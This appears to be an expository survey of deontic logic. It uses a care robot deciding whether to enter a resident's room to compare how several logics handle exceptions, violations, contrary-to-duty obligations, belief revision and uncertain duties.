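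Generalists, who think that morality has principles, can also respond by reconsidering what a principle is. Aleks Knoks's *Moral Principles: Hedged, Contributory, Mixed* (in the conference proceedings *Deontic Logic and Normative Systems*, edited by Liu, Marra and colleagues, 2021) compares two proposals and a mixture of them. A hedged principle specifies what to do and contains an "unless" clause, while a contributory principle specifies only what counts for or against an act and leaves the verdict to a further step.

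As a hedged principle, r1 becomes "if the door is closed, stay out, unless something suspends this rule", and separate rules specify that a fall or an agreed signal suspends it. As a contributory principle, r1 becomes "a closed door counts in favour of staying out", and r2 takes priority over it when there has been a fall. Under both versions, the robot stays in the corridor at t0 and enters at t1. A designer can generate the hedges mechanically by adding to each rule an exception for every stronger rule that conflicts with it.

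The versions differ in whether a rule still gives the robot a reason once an exception has been made. On the contributory version, the robot that goes in at t1 still has a reason to respect the resident's privacy, which could support further duties, such as shutting the door behind it and turning its camera away from the bed. On the hedged version, the rule no longer applies after the fall, so the designer has to write those duties separately. Ross's prima facie duties behave like contributory principles. The hedged version fits the sociable resident better, because her closed door gives the robot no reason to stay out. A care robot will probably need both kinds of principle, and choosing between them is a moral judgement about each exception.

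A robot cannot always reach a verdict from contributory principles by giving each reason a fixed number and adding up the numbers on each side, as weak constraints add up penalties within a level. Nair and Horty (2014), in *The Logic of Reasons*, treat the accumulation of reasons and the undercutting of one reason by another as problems separate from weights and priorities. Both problems can arise when the robot in the corridor hears a thud and then the alarm. If the thud set off the alarm, the two sounds are evidence of one event, and a robot that adds their weights counts it twice. If an alarm test is under way, only the alarm's weight should drop to zero. The number for each reason thus depends on which other reasons are present, and the designer has to specify that dependence with rules like the ones the numbers were meant to replace.

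## Telling an exception from a violation

A nurse finds the care robot inside a resident's room and knows that the door was closed. If the alarm had sounded, r2 defeated r1 and the robot was right to go in; otherwise, it violated r1. The entry looks the same in both cases, but an agent that confuses an exception with a violation will either excuse its own wrongs or make amends for acts its norms allowed.

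The second mistake could do harm if the robot also has a duty to leave at once after a wrongful entry. This is a contrary-to-duty obligation, which takes effect because the agent has violated another obligation. A robot that mistakes a rightful entry for a wrongful one will then leave somebody lying on the floor.

### Chisholm's four sentences

In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm published a puzzle about such obligations. It has four sentences:

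1. A certain man ought to go to the assistance of his neighbours.
2. If he goes, he ought to tell them he is coming.
3. If he does not go, he ought not to tell them he is coming.
4. He does not go.

The sentences seem consistent, and none of them seems to follow from the others. Standard deontic logic cannot preserve both features. Let g stand for "he goes" and t for "he tells them". Sentence 1 is Og and sentence 4 is ¬g. In the two conditionals, the O can stand in front of the whole conditional or only in front of its second half. The English suggests O(g → t) for sentence 2 and ¬g → O¬t for sentence 3. The trouble then takes three steps:

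- Og and O(g → t) imply Ot, by axiom K.
- ¬g and ¬g → O¬t imply O¬t, by ordinary detachment.
- Ot implies ¬O¬t, by axiom D, which contradicts O¬t.

Moving the O in sentence 2 or 3 removes the contradiction but makes that sentence redundant. If sentence 2 is g → Ot, it follows from ¬g alone, because a classical conditional is true whenever its first half is false. For the same reason, ¬g also implies "if he goes, he ought to burn their house down". If sentence 3 is O(¬g → ¬t), it follows from Og alone, because he goes in every acceptable world. Og also implies O(¬g → t), an obligation to say he is coming if he is not.

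The duty to tell the neighbours applies in the worlds where he does what he ought to do, while the duty to keep quiet applies in the actual world. Standard deontic logic evaluates both duties against only one set of acceptable worlds.

### Cancelled or only overshadowed

A logic with priorities should not resolve the conflict by letting sentence 3 override the duties it conflicts with, because the man would then escape a duty by failing to do it.

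*An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (van der Torre and Tan, 2013) analyses a set of cottage regulations that show how a program could confuse an exception with a violation. Under these regulations, there should be no fence around a cottage. If the cottage is next to a cliff, there should be a white fence. If there is a fence, it should be white. An inspector who finds a white fence should therefore treat it as a violation unless the cottage is next to a cliff.

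Both conditional rules are more specific than the ban, and both call for something the ban excludes. A program that always lets the more specific rule win will therefore find that no owner of a white fence has broken the ban, even an owner with no cliff. Van der Torre and Tan distinguish the two rules by their effect on the ban. The cliff rule cancels it, which they call overridden defeasibility. The colour rule only overshadows it, because the owner has already broken the ban and painting the fence white is now the best option. They call this factual defeasibility. The ban remains in force, so an owner with no cliff has violated it and should be penalised.

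One proposal for doubtful cases is to treat an act that breaks a norm as a violation unless a more specific norm overrides that norm. This follows the legal reasoning that offenders should have as few chances as possible to claim that their case was exceptional. The drawback is that an exception nobody has written down counts as a violation. A care robot that followed this principle would record too many violations in its first months, but that is probably better than recording too few, because staff can use the mistaken entries to find missing rules.

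Their cancelled obligations no longer count as reasons, unlike Ross's prima facie duties and the robot's r1, which still count when something stronger overrides them. For example, the ban on fences gives no reason against building one next to a cliff.

### A list of what is owed next

In rule-based logics, a designer can write the remedy into the rule itself. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo use the operator ⊗ for this in *A Defeasible Deontic Logic for Pragmatic Oddity*, a paper in the proceedings edited by Liu and colleagues. The expression a ⊗ b means that a is obligatory and that, if the agent violates this obligation, b becomes obligatory and compensates for the violation. The chain can be longer, and a breach of its last element has no remedy. For the robot, r1 becomes:

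the door is closed ⇒ ought: do not enter ⊗ leave at once ⊗ call the staff

The agent may derive a later duty in the chain only if it has derived, for every earlier element, that the element was obligatory and that the agent failed to comply with it. The usual conditions for an obligation also apply, so a stronger rule can still defeat any element.

Suppose the robot enters at t0 and there is no alarm, so r1 binds. Because the robot has entered, both checks succeed and it ought to leave at once. If it stays, it ought to call the staff. (A designer who wants it to do both immediately needs two rules, each with a chain of two elements.) The obligation not to enter remains, so the robot's log can record both a violation and a current duty.

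Now suppose the robot enters at t1. Since r2 defeats r1, the chain stops at its first element. The robot has fulfilled its duty to enter and does not have to make amends.

A designer might instead leave r1 as it was and add a separate rule, "the robot has entered ⇒ it ought to leave at once". This gives the right answer at t0 but the wrong one at t1, when the robot would be obliged to leave as soon as it reached the resident. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo note that a separate contrary-to-duty rule can apply when nobody has violated anything, because the primary obligation was not in force. Their rules can have obligations as conditions, so the designer can repair the separate rule by adding the condition "the robot ought not to enter".

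#### Pragmatic oddity

After the wrongful entry at t0, the robot ought not to enter and it ought to leave. Many deontic logics let you infer a combined obligation, O(a ∧ b), from Oa and Ob. The robot would then be obliged both to stay out of the room and to leave it, which is impossible, since it can leave only if it has gone in. Henry Prakken and Marek Sergot named this problem the pragmatic oddity. In the standard example, you ought to keep your promise, and if you break it you ought to apologise. Once you have broken it, the combined obligation is to keep the promise and apologise for not keeping it.

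If a logic forbade combining obligations, an agent with two unrelated duties could never infer that it ought to do both. Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo allow combination only if neither obligation depends on a violation of the other, and they check this by the order of steps in the proof. The agent may derive O(a ∧ b) if it can derive Oa without ¬b appearing earlier in the proof, and Ob without ¬a appearing earlier. The robot needs the fact that it entered before it can derive the duty to leave, so it may not combine that duty with the duty to stay out.

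The test also detects indirect dependence, where the breach establishes a fact that triggers the second duty. It still allows the robot to combine duties that don't depend on the breach. If the robot has to call the staff at the end of every round, it can derive that duty without mentioning the entry, and may combine it with the duty to stay out even after it has gone in. Testing any one combination takes polynomial time, but listing every combination is not feasible, because n simple statements have 2ⁿ of them.

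### Ranking worlds, and the trouble with asparagus

The two-place operator O(B/A) belongs to preference semantics, which ranks all possible worlds from better to worse rather than applying rules. B is obligatory given A if B holds in all the best A-worlds. Chisholm's sentences are consistent under a ranking that puts the worlds in which the man goes and tells his neighbours at the top, those in which he does neither below them, and the rest at the bottom. In the best worlds overall he tells his neighbours, and in the best worlds in which he stays at home he doesn't. Both obligations are true without contradiction because they concern different sets of worlds. The ranking also shows that his actual world is not one of the best.

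Exceptions are harder. Horty made the point with rules of etiquette:

1. You ought not to eat with your fingers.
2. You ought to put your napkin on your lap.
3. If you are served asparagus, you ought to eat with your fingers.

Given only the rule about fingers, a sensible diner infers that it covers asparagus too. When she learns the asparagus rule, she should withdraw that inference but still infer that the napkin goes on her lap. Classical preference logic does not let her withdraw an inference when she learns a new rule, because its consequence relation is monotonic.

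A single ranking also has an absurd consequence. By the rule about fingers, nobody eats with their fingers in any of the best worlds overall. If somebody in one of these worlds were served asparagus, that world would also be one of the best asparagus worlds, so by the asparagus rule people in it would eat with their fingers, which is a contradiction. So nobody is served asparagus in the best worlds, which means that you ought not to be served any. The exception has become forbidden, which Parent (2026) calls the fallacy of the prohibited exception in *Defeasible Conditional Obligation in a Two-tiered Preference-based Semantics (Extended Version)*.

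A single ranking places both exceptional cases and cases in which somebody has done wrong below the top, so their position does not distinguish them. For example, if the exception is that the resident has ordered dinner in her room, the ranking implies that she ought not to order dinner. This fault is easy to miss in the care robot's example because the same argument, with r1 and r2, shows that the resident ought not to fall, and nobody objects to that conclusion.

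One earlier system, by James Delgrande, ranks worlds so that asparagus is not forbidden, but it loses the general rule about fingers. Parent calls this loss the drowning effect. It matters when checking compliance because, under this system, a diner who eats soup with her fingers violates nothing.

### Two orderings

Parent's remedy, published in April 2026, ranks worlds twice, by how normal they are and by how good they are. The designer supplies statements about what normally happens, such as "normally, you are not served asparagus". A world is more normal if fewer of these statements are false in it, with the more specific statements counting first. One world is at least as good as another if every obligation violated in the first is also violated in the second. An obligation does not count as violated in a world where the condition of a more specific, overriding obligation holds.

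With the napkin left out, there are four kinds of dinner:

| Dinner | Obligation violated | Among the most normal? |
|---|---|---|
| No asparagus, cutlery | None | Yes |
| No asparagus, fingers | Not to use fingers | Yes |
| Asparagus, fingers | None | No |
| Asparagus, cutlery | To use fingers for asparagus | No |

"It ought to be that B, if A" now depends on a comparison between the most normal worlds with A and B and the most normal worlds with A and not B. The obligation holds if the first group contains a world that no world in the second equals or betters.

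For the general rule, we compare the first two rows, where eating with cutlery is better. Among asparagus dinners, eating with the fingers is better. Asparagus would be forbidden only if some dinner without it were better than every dinner with it. But no dinner is better than asparagus eaten with the fingers, because that violates nothing, so the exception is unusual but not wrong.

The definition of overriding excludes contrary-to-duty obligations. One obligation overrides another if their demands are incompatible, its condition is strictly more specific than the other's, and that condition can hold while the other obligation is obeyed. The robot can obey r1, the duty to stay out, while the resident is on the floor, so r2 can override r1. This requires the designer to write r2's condition as "the door is closed and the resident has fallen", because the system recognises specificity and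 has no priorities. Once the robot has entered, it cannot obey r1, so the duty to leave cannot override r1. Without the third requirement, the duty to leave would cancel r1 whenever the robot entered, and entering would never count as a violation.

In the two-tiered system, an obligation's conditions cannot include other obligations, so the designer has to write "if the robot has entered, it ought to leave" rather than "if it has entered wrongly". Parent proves that an obligation carries over to more specific circumstances unless something overrides it. The robot that enters at t1 therefore ought to leave at once, as it did under the separate rule in defeasible deontic logic. To prevent this, the designer has to add a norm that the robot should stay if the resident has fallen. The ⊗ chain needs no such norm because it ties the remedy to the breach of a duty, not just to the act of entering.

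Expectations can also affect obligations. Parent's example includes the statement that you normally eat asparagus at the restaurant. His definitions then imply that you ought to eat with your fingers there, even if nobody has brought any food yet. This is reasonable as a guess about the evening, but a robot that acted on such a guess would walk into a room without waiting for an alarm if it worked in a corridor where a closed door usually meant that someone had fallen.

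Parent leaves ranking obligations by strength and mechanising the reasoning to future work. Parent does show that, in a simplified version of the system without the normality statements, deciding whether an obligation follows is no harder than cautious reasoning in default logic.

A second ordering does not by itself separate exceptions from violations. *Deontic Defeasible Description Logic* (Casini, Meyer and colleagues, July 2026) also ranks expectations and norms separately. It uses a description logic, a language for stating how categories relate, which suits large collections of legal or medical concepts. In one of its examples, PhD students should not pay taxes, but those who work should. In another, killing is forbidden, but anyone who kills should do it gently. The paper's procedure classes both working students and killers as exceptional, and defines an exceptional category as one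 that nothing ought to belong to. Under that definition, it ought to be that no PhD student works. The exception is again prohibited because the paper's ranking of norms, unlike Parent's, does not discount the general norm when a more specific one overrides it.

Their system does connect expectations to duties in a way the robot could use. From "PhD students usually do not work" and "people who do not work should not pay taxes", it derives that PhD students presumably should not pay taxes. The robot's inference from an alarm to a fall, and from the fall to a duty, has the same form. Adding norms and expectations does not change the worst-case complexity class of reasoning, which is exponential time, as it is for the underlying description logic.

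### Starting from what is allowed

The designer of a cautious robot may prefer to list what the robot is allowed to do and have it refrain from everything else. In *From Explicit Allowances to Defeasible Deontic Operators* (2025), Ciabattoni, Dik and colleagues rank states using such a list. One state is at least as good as another if it satisfies every explicit allowance that the other satisfies. An act is implicitly permitted in given circumstances if it occurs in at least one of the best states where those circumstances hold. It is defeasibly obligatory if the premises imply that the act is permitted and do not imply that omitting it is permitted, so adding an allowance can remove an obligation.

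The list for asparagus contains "you do not eat with your fingers" and "if you are served asparagus, you eat with your fingers". Ciabattoni and colleagues also assume that one can eat without using one's fingers and can eat asparagus with them. They derive the general ban on fingers and the duty to use them for asparagus, but not a ban on asparagus. If they add an allowance to wash one's hands after eating with one's fingers, they derive a duty to wash, and the ban that the diner has broken still applies.

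The result about asparagus no longer holds if we add the harmless premise that one can eat a meal without asparagus and without using one's fingers. Such a meal satisfies both allowances, so the best states are exactly those that satisfy both, and none of them contains asparagus. By the paper's definitions, asparagus is then defeasibly prohibited, because the premises imply that going without it is permitted but do not imply that having it is. The original premises avoid this conclusion only because they leave open whether such a meal is possible. Since it obviously is, the explicit-allowance semantics does not seem to have solved Horty's problem.

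In the paper's case study, a mobile robot is at a traffic light that is red, green or flashing orange. The robot may cross on green, and it may cross on green or orange if no vehicle is approaching from the right. Ciabattoni and colleagues assume that crossing is possible when the light is green and nothing is coming from the right. From this assumption and the two allowances, they derive permission to cross on green, and permission to cross when the light is not red and nothing is coming from the right. They cannot derive permission on red, or on orange when the robot knows nothing about other traffic, so a robot that acts only on derived permissions will wait in both cases.

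The study is a set of derivations on paper, and it tests only exceptions, since the robot never has to work out its obligations after crossing on red. The conclusions also depend heavily on what the designer lists as possible. A robot that sees an orange light and a clear road still cannot derive permission to cross, because no premise guarantees that crossing on orange is possible.

Checking whether a formula is valid in this logic is PSPACE-complete when the list of allowances is the same in every state. Problems in this class can be solved with memory that grows polynomially with the input, but the hardest probably take exponential time. The same task is in co-NP, a presumably easier class, for the older logic that this one extends, which has no explicit allowances. Ciabattoni and colleagues prove that some formulas have only models with exponentially many states, so a program cannot always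 search for a small one. They translate the question into a quantified Boolean formula, for which fast solvers exist.

### Facts narrow, norms reorder

The systems described so far take in all their facts and norms at once. In van der Torre and Tan's update semantics, each sentence instead updates the agent's state, and facts and norms change different parts of it. The state contains all possible worlds, the subset of worlds that are still open, and two rankings of worlds, one by ideality and one by normality. At the start, every world is open and all worlds are equal in both rankings.

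Adding a fact removes the open worlds in which it is false and leaves the rankings unchanged. Adding a norm of the form "normally, A ought to be done if B" changes only the rankings. Among the most normal B-worlds, those with A become better than those without. If an earlier norm already ranks these worlds the other way, adding the new norm first makes the B-worlds exceptional, then removes the earlier preference among them, and finally adds the new preference.

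The care robot starts with r1, which makes staying out better than entering, whether or not the resident has fallen. When r2 is added, it conflicts with r1 in the worlds where the resident has fallen. It marks those worlds as exceptional and makes entering better than staying out there. In the worlds without a fall, staying out is still better.

The test for a violation uses both rankings and separates what the agent controls from what it does not. The robot decides whether to enter, but the fall is outside its control. There is a violation if each of the most normal worlds still open is worse than some world that is no longer open, is at least as normal, and has the same uncontrolled facts.

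If the robot enters at t0, it has entered in every world that remains open. In the most normal of these worlds, nobody has fallen. The entry is a violation because it closed off a better and equally normal world, in which nobody falls and the robot stays in the corridor. This holds even though the robot has not proved that nobody fell, because the mere possibility of a fall does not excuse the entry.

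If the agent enters at t1, the only open worlds are those with a fall and an entry. Given the same facts outside its control, its alternative was to stay in the corridor with the resident on the floor, which is worse, so entering is not a violation.

The robot's next obligation depends on when the designer added the duty to leave. This duty has the same form as the rule that any fence should be white, for which van der Torre and Tan work out the result of every order. If the designer adds it before r2, it makes leaving better in all the worlds where the robot has entered, including those where someone has fallen. If the designer adds it after r2, it affects only the normal worlds, in which nobody has fallen. A robot that applied its norms in the order it received them could therefore be obliged to leave immediately at t1 because of the order of lines in a file.

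Van der Torre and Tan also define a stricter kind of inference, which keeps only the conclusions that hold in every order where the final state still accepts all the premises. A robot that reasons this way owes a departure after the entry at t0 but not after the one at t1. This inference requires more computation because the number of possible orders grows factorially with the number of norms. Three norms have six possible orders, and ten have more than three and a half million.

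The two sets of worlds also resolve Chisholm's puzzle. Among all the worlds, the best are those in which the man goes and tells his neighbours. Among the open worlds, in which he does not go, the best are those in which he keeps quiet. Van der Torre and Tan call the full set the context of justification, used to judge what he has done, and the open worlds the context of deliberation, used to decide what he should do now. The care robot needs the full set to judge its past actions in its log, and the open worlds to choose its next action.

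Facts in this semantics can only close worlds, not reopen them. If the robot records that someone fell and then records that nobody fell, no open world remains, and the state becomes what van der Torre and Tan call absurd. The robot can tell an exception from a violation as long as its facts are right, but it cannot retract them.

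## How new information changes what the agent ought to do

If the robot hears at t2 that the resident is not on the floor, either it was wrong about the fall or she has got up since. Logicians handle the first case with belief revision, which corrects beliefs about a situation that has not changed, and the second with belief update, which adjusts beliefs to a change in the situation.

### Correcting and updating

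The standard theory of revision comes from a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson and goes by their initials, AGM. Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, set out its eight postulates. The agent has a belief set K, which contains everything that follows from it, and K ∘ φ is the belief set after the agent learns φ. Three requirements do most of the work:

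- Success: φ is in K ∘ φ.
- Persistence: if φ is consistent with K, then K ∘ φ contains exactly what follows from K and φ together.
- Consistency: K ∘ φ is consistent unless φ is itself a contradiction.

When φ contradicts K, the postulates don't determine which old beliefs the agent should give up. An agent that obeys them behaves as if it had ranked all possible worlds by plausibility and then adopted whatever is true in the most plausible worlds where φ holds. When the care robot learns at t2(a) that nobody fell, it could conclude that the alarm is broken or that the staff are testing it. Either conclusion satisfies the postulates, so the designer's ranking determines whether the robot reports a fault.

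Update began with databases. In Friedman and Halpern's example, a database places table 7 in office 1, and a new entry places it in office 2. The sensible conclusion is that somebody has moved the table, and the earlier entry may have been perfectly correct. In *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1991; online 2009), Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon gave postulates for this operation. They wrote μ ◇ φ for the result of updating μ, a sentence that sums up the agent's beliefs, with the news φ. Update also has a success postulate, and news that the agent already believes changes nothing. The postulate that separates update most clearly from revision is

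(μ₁ ∨ μ₂) ◇ φ ↔ (μ₁ ◇ φ) ∨ (μ₂ ◇ φ).

An agent that thinks either of two situations may hold must update each separately and keep both results. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved that an update operator satisfies all their postulates exactly when it is based on some measure of distance between worlds. For each world the agent thought possible, the operator finds the nearest worlds in which the new information φ is true, and the agent then considers all of those worlds possible.

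### Two residents, one message

Suppose the care robot knows that exactly one of two residents needs help, but not which. It has a default duty to check on each resident unless it believes that resident does not need help. Then it hears "resident 1 needs help".

| Possible at the start | If the message is a correction | If the message reports a fresh fall |
|---|---|---|
| Only resident 1 needs help | Still possible | No change |
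| Only resident 2 needs help | Ruled out | Both need help |

If the robot treats the message as a correction, it learns which of the two worlds it was in all along. The world in the second row contradicts the message, so only the first is left. The robot concludes that resident 2 does not need help, so it no longer has to check on her.

If the robot treats the message as news of a fresh fall, it updates each world it considers possible separately. A world where only resident 1 needed help stays the same. A world where only resident 2 needed help is replaced by the nearest world in which resident 1 needs help. That is the world where both need help, because it differs from the old one in a single fact. The world where only resident 1 needs help differs in two, since resident 2 would also have to recover. The robot now believes that either resident 1 alone or both residents need help, so it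 still has a duty to check on resident 2.

When the message is a correction, Persistence determines the result, because the message is consistent with what the robot believed. The update postulates are less strict. They guarantee that the robot does not simply discard the world where only resident 2 needed help, but the designer's measure of distance determines what replaces that world. Counting changed facts is a suitable measure for falls, which happen independently. It works less well for tracking which room contains the home's only hoist, because news that somebody had just moved the hoist to room 1 should imply that it is no longer in room 2.

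Counting changed facts can also go wrong when the robot hears about a fall. Suppose that neither resident needed help this morning, and the robot then hears that resident 1 or resident 2 has fallen. The nearest worlds are those in which only one has fallen, since a second fall would be a further change. The robot therefore believes that exactly one resident needs help, although the report allowed for both having fallen. If it finds resident 1 on the floor and concludes that resident 2 did not fall, it will not check on resident 2. Herzig and Rifi, in *Propositional belief base update and minimal change*, argue that an update with "A or B" should not amount to an update with "A or B but not both". They compared ten update operators from the literature and found that most of them violate most of Katsuno and Mendelzon's postulates. In their view, all but one of the violated postulates are undesirable.

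### Static sentences in a changing world

Revision can be used in a changing world, so Friedman and Halpern consider it somewhat misleading to say, as people often do, that revision is for static worlds and update for changing ones. Revision requires the sentences describing the world to keep their truth values, which they can do even if the world changes. "The block is on the table" may be true now and false in a minute, but "the block is on the table at time 0" is either always true or always false. A designer can therefore let the robot use revision by replacing every fluent (a statement whose truth can change) with a family of time-stamped statements.

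Friedman and Halpern formalised belief change using histories, which are complete accounts of what happens from moment to moment. The agent first orders histories by plausibility. When it observes something, it discards the histories that do not fit and keeps the order of the rest, much like conditioning a probability on evidence. Revision and update both work this way but start from different assumptions. Revision assumes that no statement changes its truth value within a history and that any two sets of histories can be compared in plausibility. Update assumes that every sequence of situations is possible and that the agent compares two histories at the first point where they differ, judging the one with the smaller change there more plausible.

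That preference has the odd consequence that an agent following update always explains a surprise by a recent change and never corrects a belief about the past. In their borrowed-car example, a woman parks outside her house with a full tank and goes indoors. When she comes out, the car is where she left it, but then she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband also has keys, so perhaps he used the car while she was indoors. The agent will conclude instead that the fuel disappeared after she came out, because a history in which he drove the car has its first abnormal event earlier.

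The care robot would make the same mistake. Suppose that at t2 it hears only a nurse's report that the resident is on her feet. If the robot uses update, it will always conclude that she fell and got up. If it uses revision without time stamps, "has fallen" cannot change its truth value, so the robot will always conclude that the alarm was false. Neither conclusion depends on how often alarms are false or how often residents get up unaided, though it should depend on both. If 30 alarms in 100 are false, and residents get up unaided after 7 of the 70 real falls, the report fits 37 cases, 30 of which are false alarms. A robot with time stamps and a sensible ordering of histories will then believe that nobody fell, and it can drop that belief if the resident mentions a bruise.

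Both theories also assume that an observation carries no information beyond its content. In Friedman and Halpern's counterexample, a trekker in Nepal who observes that it is raining in Boston can infer that there is cable television in Nepal. A care robot loses this kind of information if it records a resident's call for help only as "resident 1 needs help", since the call also shows that she is conscious.

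### Explaining and judging the robot's delay

Ross held that the facts determine an agent's duty. On that view, in version (a) the robot never had a duty to enter, whereas in version (b) it had one that has since lapsed.

| | (a) Nobody fell | (b) She got up |
|---|---|---|
| Duty at t1, by the facts | Stay out | Enter |
| Duty at t1, by the evidence | Enter | Enter |
| Correct change to the log | Withdraw "she fell" | Add the time she got up |

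Suppose the robot dawdled in the corridor for four minutes. In version (b), the home owes the resident an explanation. In version (a), the robot broke no duty, judged by the facts, but it would have dawdled even if the alarm had been real, so an engineer has just as much reason to find out why. A log that records only breaches judged by the facts would miss this fault.

Suppose instead that the robot went in at once. In version (a), the closed door was a binding reason to stay out, so by the facts the robot violated r1. It would be unfair to blame it, or its designer, if the alarm was normally reliable. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, discuss a similar case from the film *The Verdict*. A hospital chart wrongly shows that a patient has not eaten for hours. The anaesthetist relies on the chart, gives an anaesthetic that is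 deadly after a meal, and the patient dies. She caused the death but is not culpable, because her false belief was justified. She can also say that, given her beliefs, she did what she ought to have done.

The robot therefore needs to distinguish an excused violation from an exception. The alarm excuses the entry in (a), whereas in (b) the fall defeated r1, so there was no violation to excuse. The distinction affects what the robot does next, because under the chain "do not enter ⊗ leave at once" it acquires the duty to leave only by violating the duty to stay out. If its log keeps "I ought to have entered" after the alarm proves false, there is no violation, and the robot can stay in the bedroom without breaching the chain. If it corrects the facts for t1 and reapplies its rules, it finds that it broke r1 and has to leave. To derive the duty to leave and still excuse the entry, the robot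 needs to record two times for each statement in the log, the time the statement is about and the time the robot came to believe it.

### Derive the duties again or edit them

A programmer might prefer to edit the robot's list of obligations instead of reapplying all the rules. Suppose the robot also has a rule that if it ought to enter, it ought to postpone the medicine round. At t1 the robot adds "enter" and "postpone the medicine round" to its list and deletes "stay out". At t2(a) it learns that nobody fell, so it deletes its belief in the fall and the duty to enter.

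The list now has two errors. It still includes the duty "postpone the medicine round", which keeps other residents waiting for their medicine because of a fall that never happened. It is also missing "stay out", which the robot deleted at t1 and has not restored.

If the robot derives its duties again, it starts from the facts that the door is closed, the alarm sounded and nobody fell. The belief rule cannot override a given fact, so the robot no longer infers a fall from the alarm, and it discards r2. The postponement rule also fails, and r1 applies unopposed, without anyone having to write an instruction for undoing the earlier conclusions.

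Editing the stored conclusions can also remove too much. If the robot ought to alert the staff both because of the fall and because it has finished its round, it must keep that duty when the report of the fall turns out to be false. A program called a truth maintenance system can handle this by storing every argument for each conclusion and deleting the conclusion only when the last argument fails. That may be worth the trouble in a logic where deriving everything again takes a long time, but defeasible deontic logic is fast enough that there is little reason to edit.

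Applying belief revision directly to the list of obligations would not solve the problem, because a belief set does not record which beliefs depend on others. "The robot ought to postpone the medicine round" is consistent with "the robot has no duty to enter", so a method that removes as little as possible may well keep the outdated duty. Korpusik, Łukaszewicz and Madalińska-Bugaj, in *Revising Structured Knowledge Bases*, criticise traditional theories of revision for giving every piece of information the same status. They separate what an agent has observed or been told from its general knowledge, some of which is defeasible.

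Friedman and Halpern give another reason to keep the observations. Suppose the robot believes that the alarm and the pressure mat on the bedroom floor both work, but trusts the mat more. When it learns that at least one of them is faulty, it concludes that the alarm is. If a technician had confirmed beforehand that the alarm worked, the robot should conclude that the mat is faulty instead. But the robot already believed that the alarm worked, so under the AGM postulates the technician's confirmation left its belief set unchanged, and it has to reach the same conclusion with or without that confirmation. If the alarm is sounding while the mat registers nothing, the robot's duty at the door depends on which device it thinks is faulty. Friedman and Halpern's remedy is to let revision depend on everything the agent has observed, not just on what it currently believes.

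The designer has to decide what counts as an observation. The models treat every observation as true, so an agent that observes both "she fell at t1" and "she did not fall at t1" has inconsistent beliefs from then on. The robot should therefore record "the alarm sounded at t1", which stays true even if the alarm was false, and treat the fall as an inference it can give up. A real robot's history will also include its own actions, which change the situation. Sometimes the norms also change between derivations.

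### Ten miners and two shafts

So far the robot either believed there had been a fall or did not, but an agent often knows only that one of several things is true. Kolodny and MacFarlane (2010), in *Ifs and Oughts*, discuss a case they credit to Donald Regan, by way of Derek Parfit. Ten miners are trapped together in shaft A or in shaft B, and nobody outside knows which. Flood water is coming, and there are enough sandbags to block one shaft. If the rescuers block the shaft the miners are in, all ten live, but if they block the other, all ten die. If they block neither, the water divides and only the miner lowest in the shaft drowns.

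Let p be the probability that the miners are in A. The expected numbers of survivors are

- block A: 10p
- block B: 10(1 − p)
- block neither: 9

Blocking A beats blocking neither only if 10p > 9, that is, if p is above 0.9. Likewise, blocking B is best only if p is below 0.1. In between, blocking neither saves the most lives on average. With no evidence either way, p is 0.5 and blocking either shaft saves only five miners on average.

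The puzzle is that each of these sentences seems true:

1. We ought to block neither shaft.
2. If the miners are in A, we ought to block A.
3. If the miners are in B, we ought to block B.
4. The miners are in A or they are in B.

Sentences 2, 3 and 4 seem to entail that either we ought to block A or we ought to block B, which contradicts sentence 1.

The case is awkward for Ross's view of duty, because an omniscient rescuer would block the shaft with the miners in it. The actual rescuers know this, so they know that their duty in Ross's sense is to block one of the shafts, wherever the miners are. Yet blocking either shaft would be reckless. A robot that treated its derived obligations as estimates of the objective duty, and acted on the most likely one, would have to block a shaft.

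Kolodny and MacFarlane argue that the fault lies with modus ponens, the inference from "if p, then q" and "p" to "q". They argue that the usual ways out fail, which are to deny one of the premises, to treat "ought" as ambiguous between an objective and a subjective sense, or to give sentences 2 and 3 a less obvious logical form. That form could put the whole conditional inside the "ought" or use a two-place operator like O(p/q).

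On their account, what we ought to do depends on a body of information. To evaluate "if the miners are in A, we ought to block A", we add "the miners are in A" to our information and ask what would be best then. Blocking A would be best, so the conditional is true. Suppose the miners are in A but we do not know it. The conditional and its condition are then both true, but on our actual information it is false that we ought to block A, so modus ponens fails. It is reliable when we know that the condition holds, as we usually do when we use it.

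This makes very little difference to a rule-based robot, since a rule doesn't become applicable just because its condition is true. If a robot has sentences 2 and 3 as rules and knows only that the miners are in one shaft or the other, it can apply neither rule. It therefore doesn't derive the contradiction, but it doesn't derive sentence 1 either. The designer has to add a default to block neither shaft and rank the two rules above it. Someone must first have compared the numbers and decided how sure the robot must be before it treats the miners' location as established.

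Philosophers still disagree about the diagnosis. According to Caso (2026), in *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals*, Kolodny and MacFarlane require any theory of "ought" to make its interpretation depend on information and to accept that modus ponens fails for it. Dowell, in *Contextualist Solutions to Three Puzzles about Practical Conditionals*, replies that it is enough to let the meaning of "ought" vary with the context. Charlow argues that giving up modus ponens blocks the contradiction without explaining it, and that an explanation would have to show how what we know affects the ranking of our possible actions. Carr, in *The If P, Ought P Problem*, finds two separate ways in which "ought" depends on information and objects that Kolodny and MacFarlane's account makes them vary together. A robot's designer can probably set aside the dispute over modus ponens but still faces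 Charlow's question, because the robot needs a rule for ranking actions based on evidence.

### Objective and subjective oughts

Many logicians of action accept that "ought" is ambiguous, which Kolodny and MacFarlane deny. On this view, the rescuers objectively ought to block the shaft that the miners are in, but subjectively ought to block neither shaft. These claims are consistent because they use "ought" in different senses.

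The main difficulty for this view is advice. MacFarlane and Kolodny, in *What You Ought to Believe*, give an example about belief. Somebody who has not seen how a coin landed ought not to believe that it landed heads, but somebody who has seen heads can still tell him that he ought to believe it. Similarly, if a nurse calls down the corridor "you ought to stay out, that alarm is false", she is answering the same question that the robot has just answered wrongly. If her "ought" were objective and the robot's subjective, they would not disagree, and the robot would have no reason to change its mind. The designer can fix this by having the robot add what her advice implies to its facts and derive its duties again. This works, but it also suggests that the robot has been answering one question all along, with better and better information.

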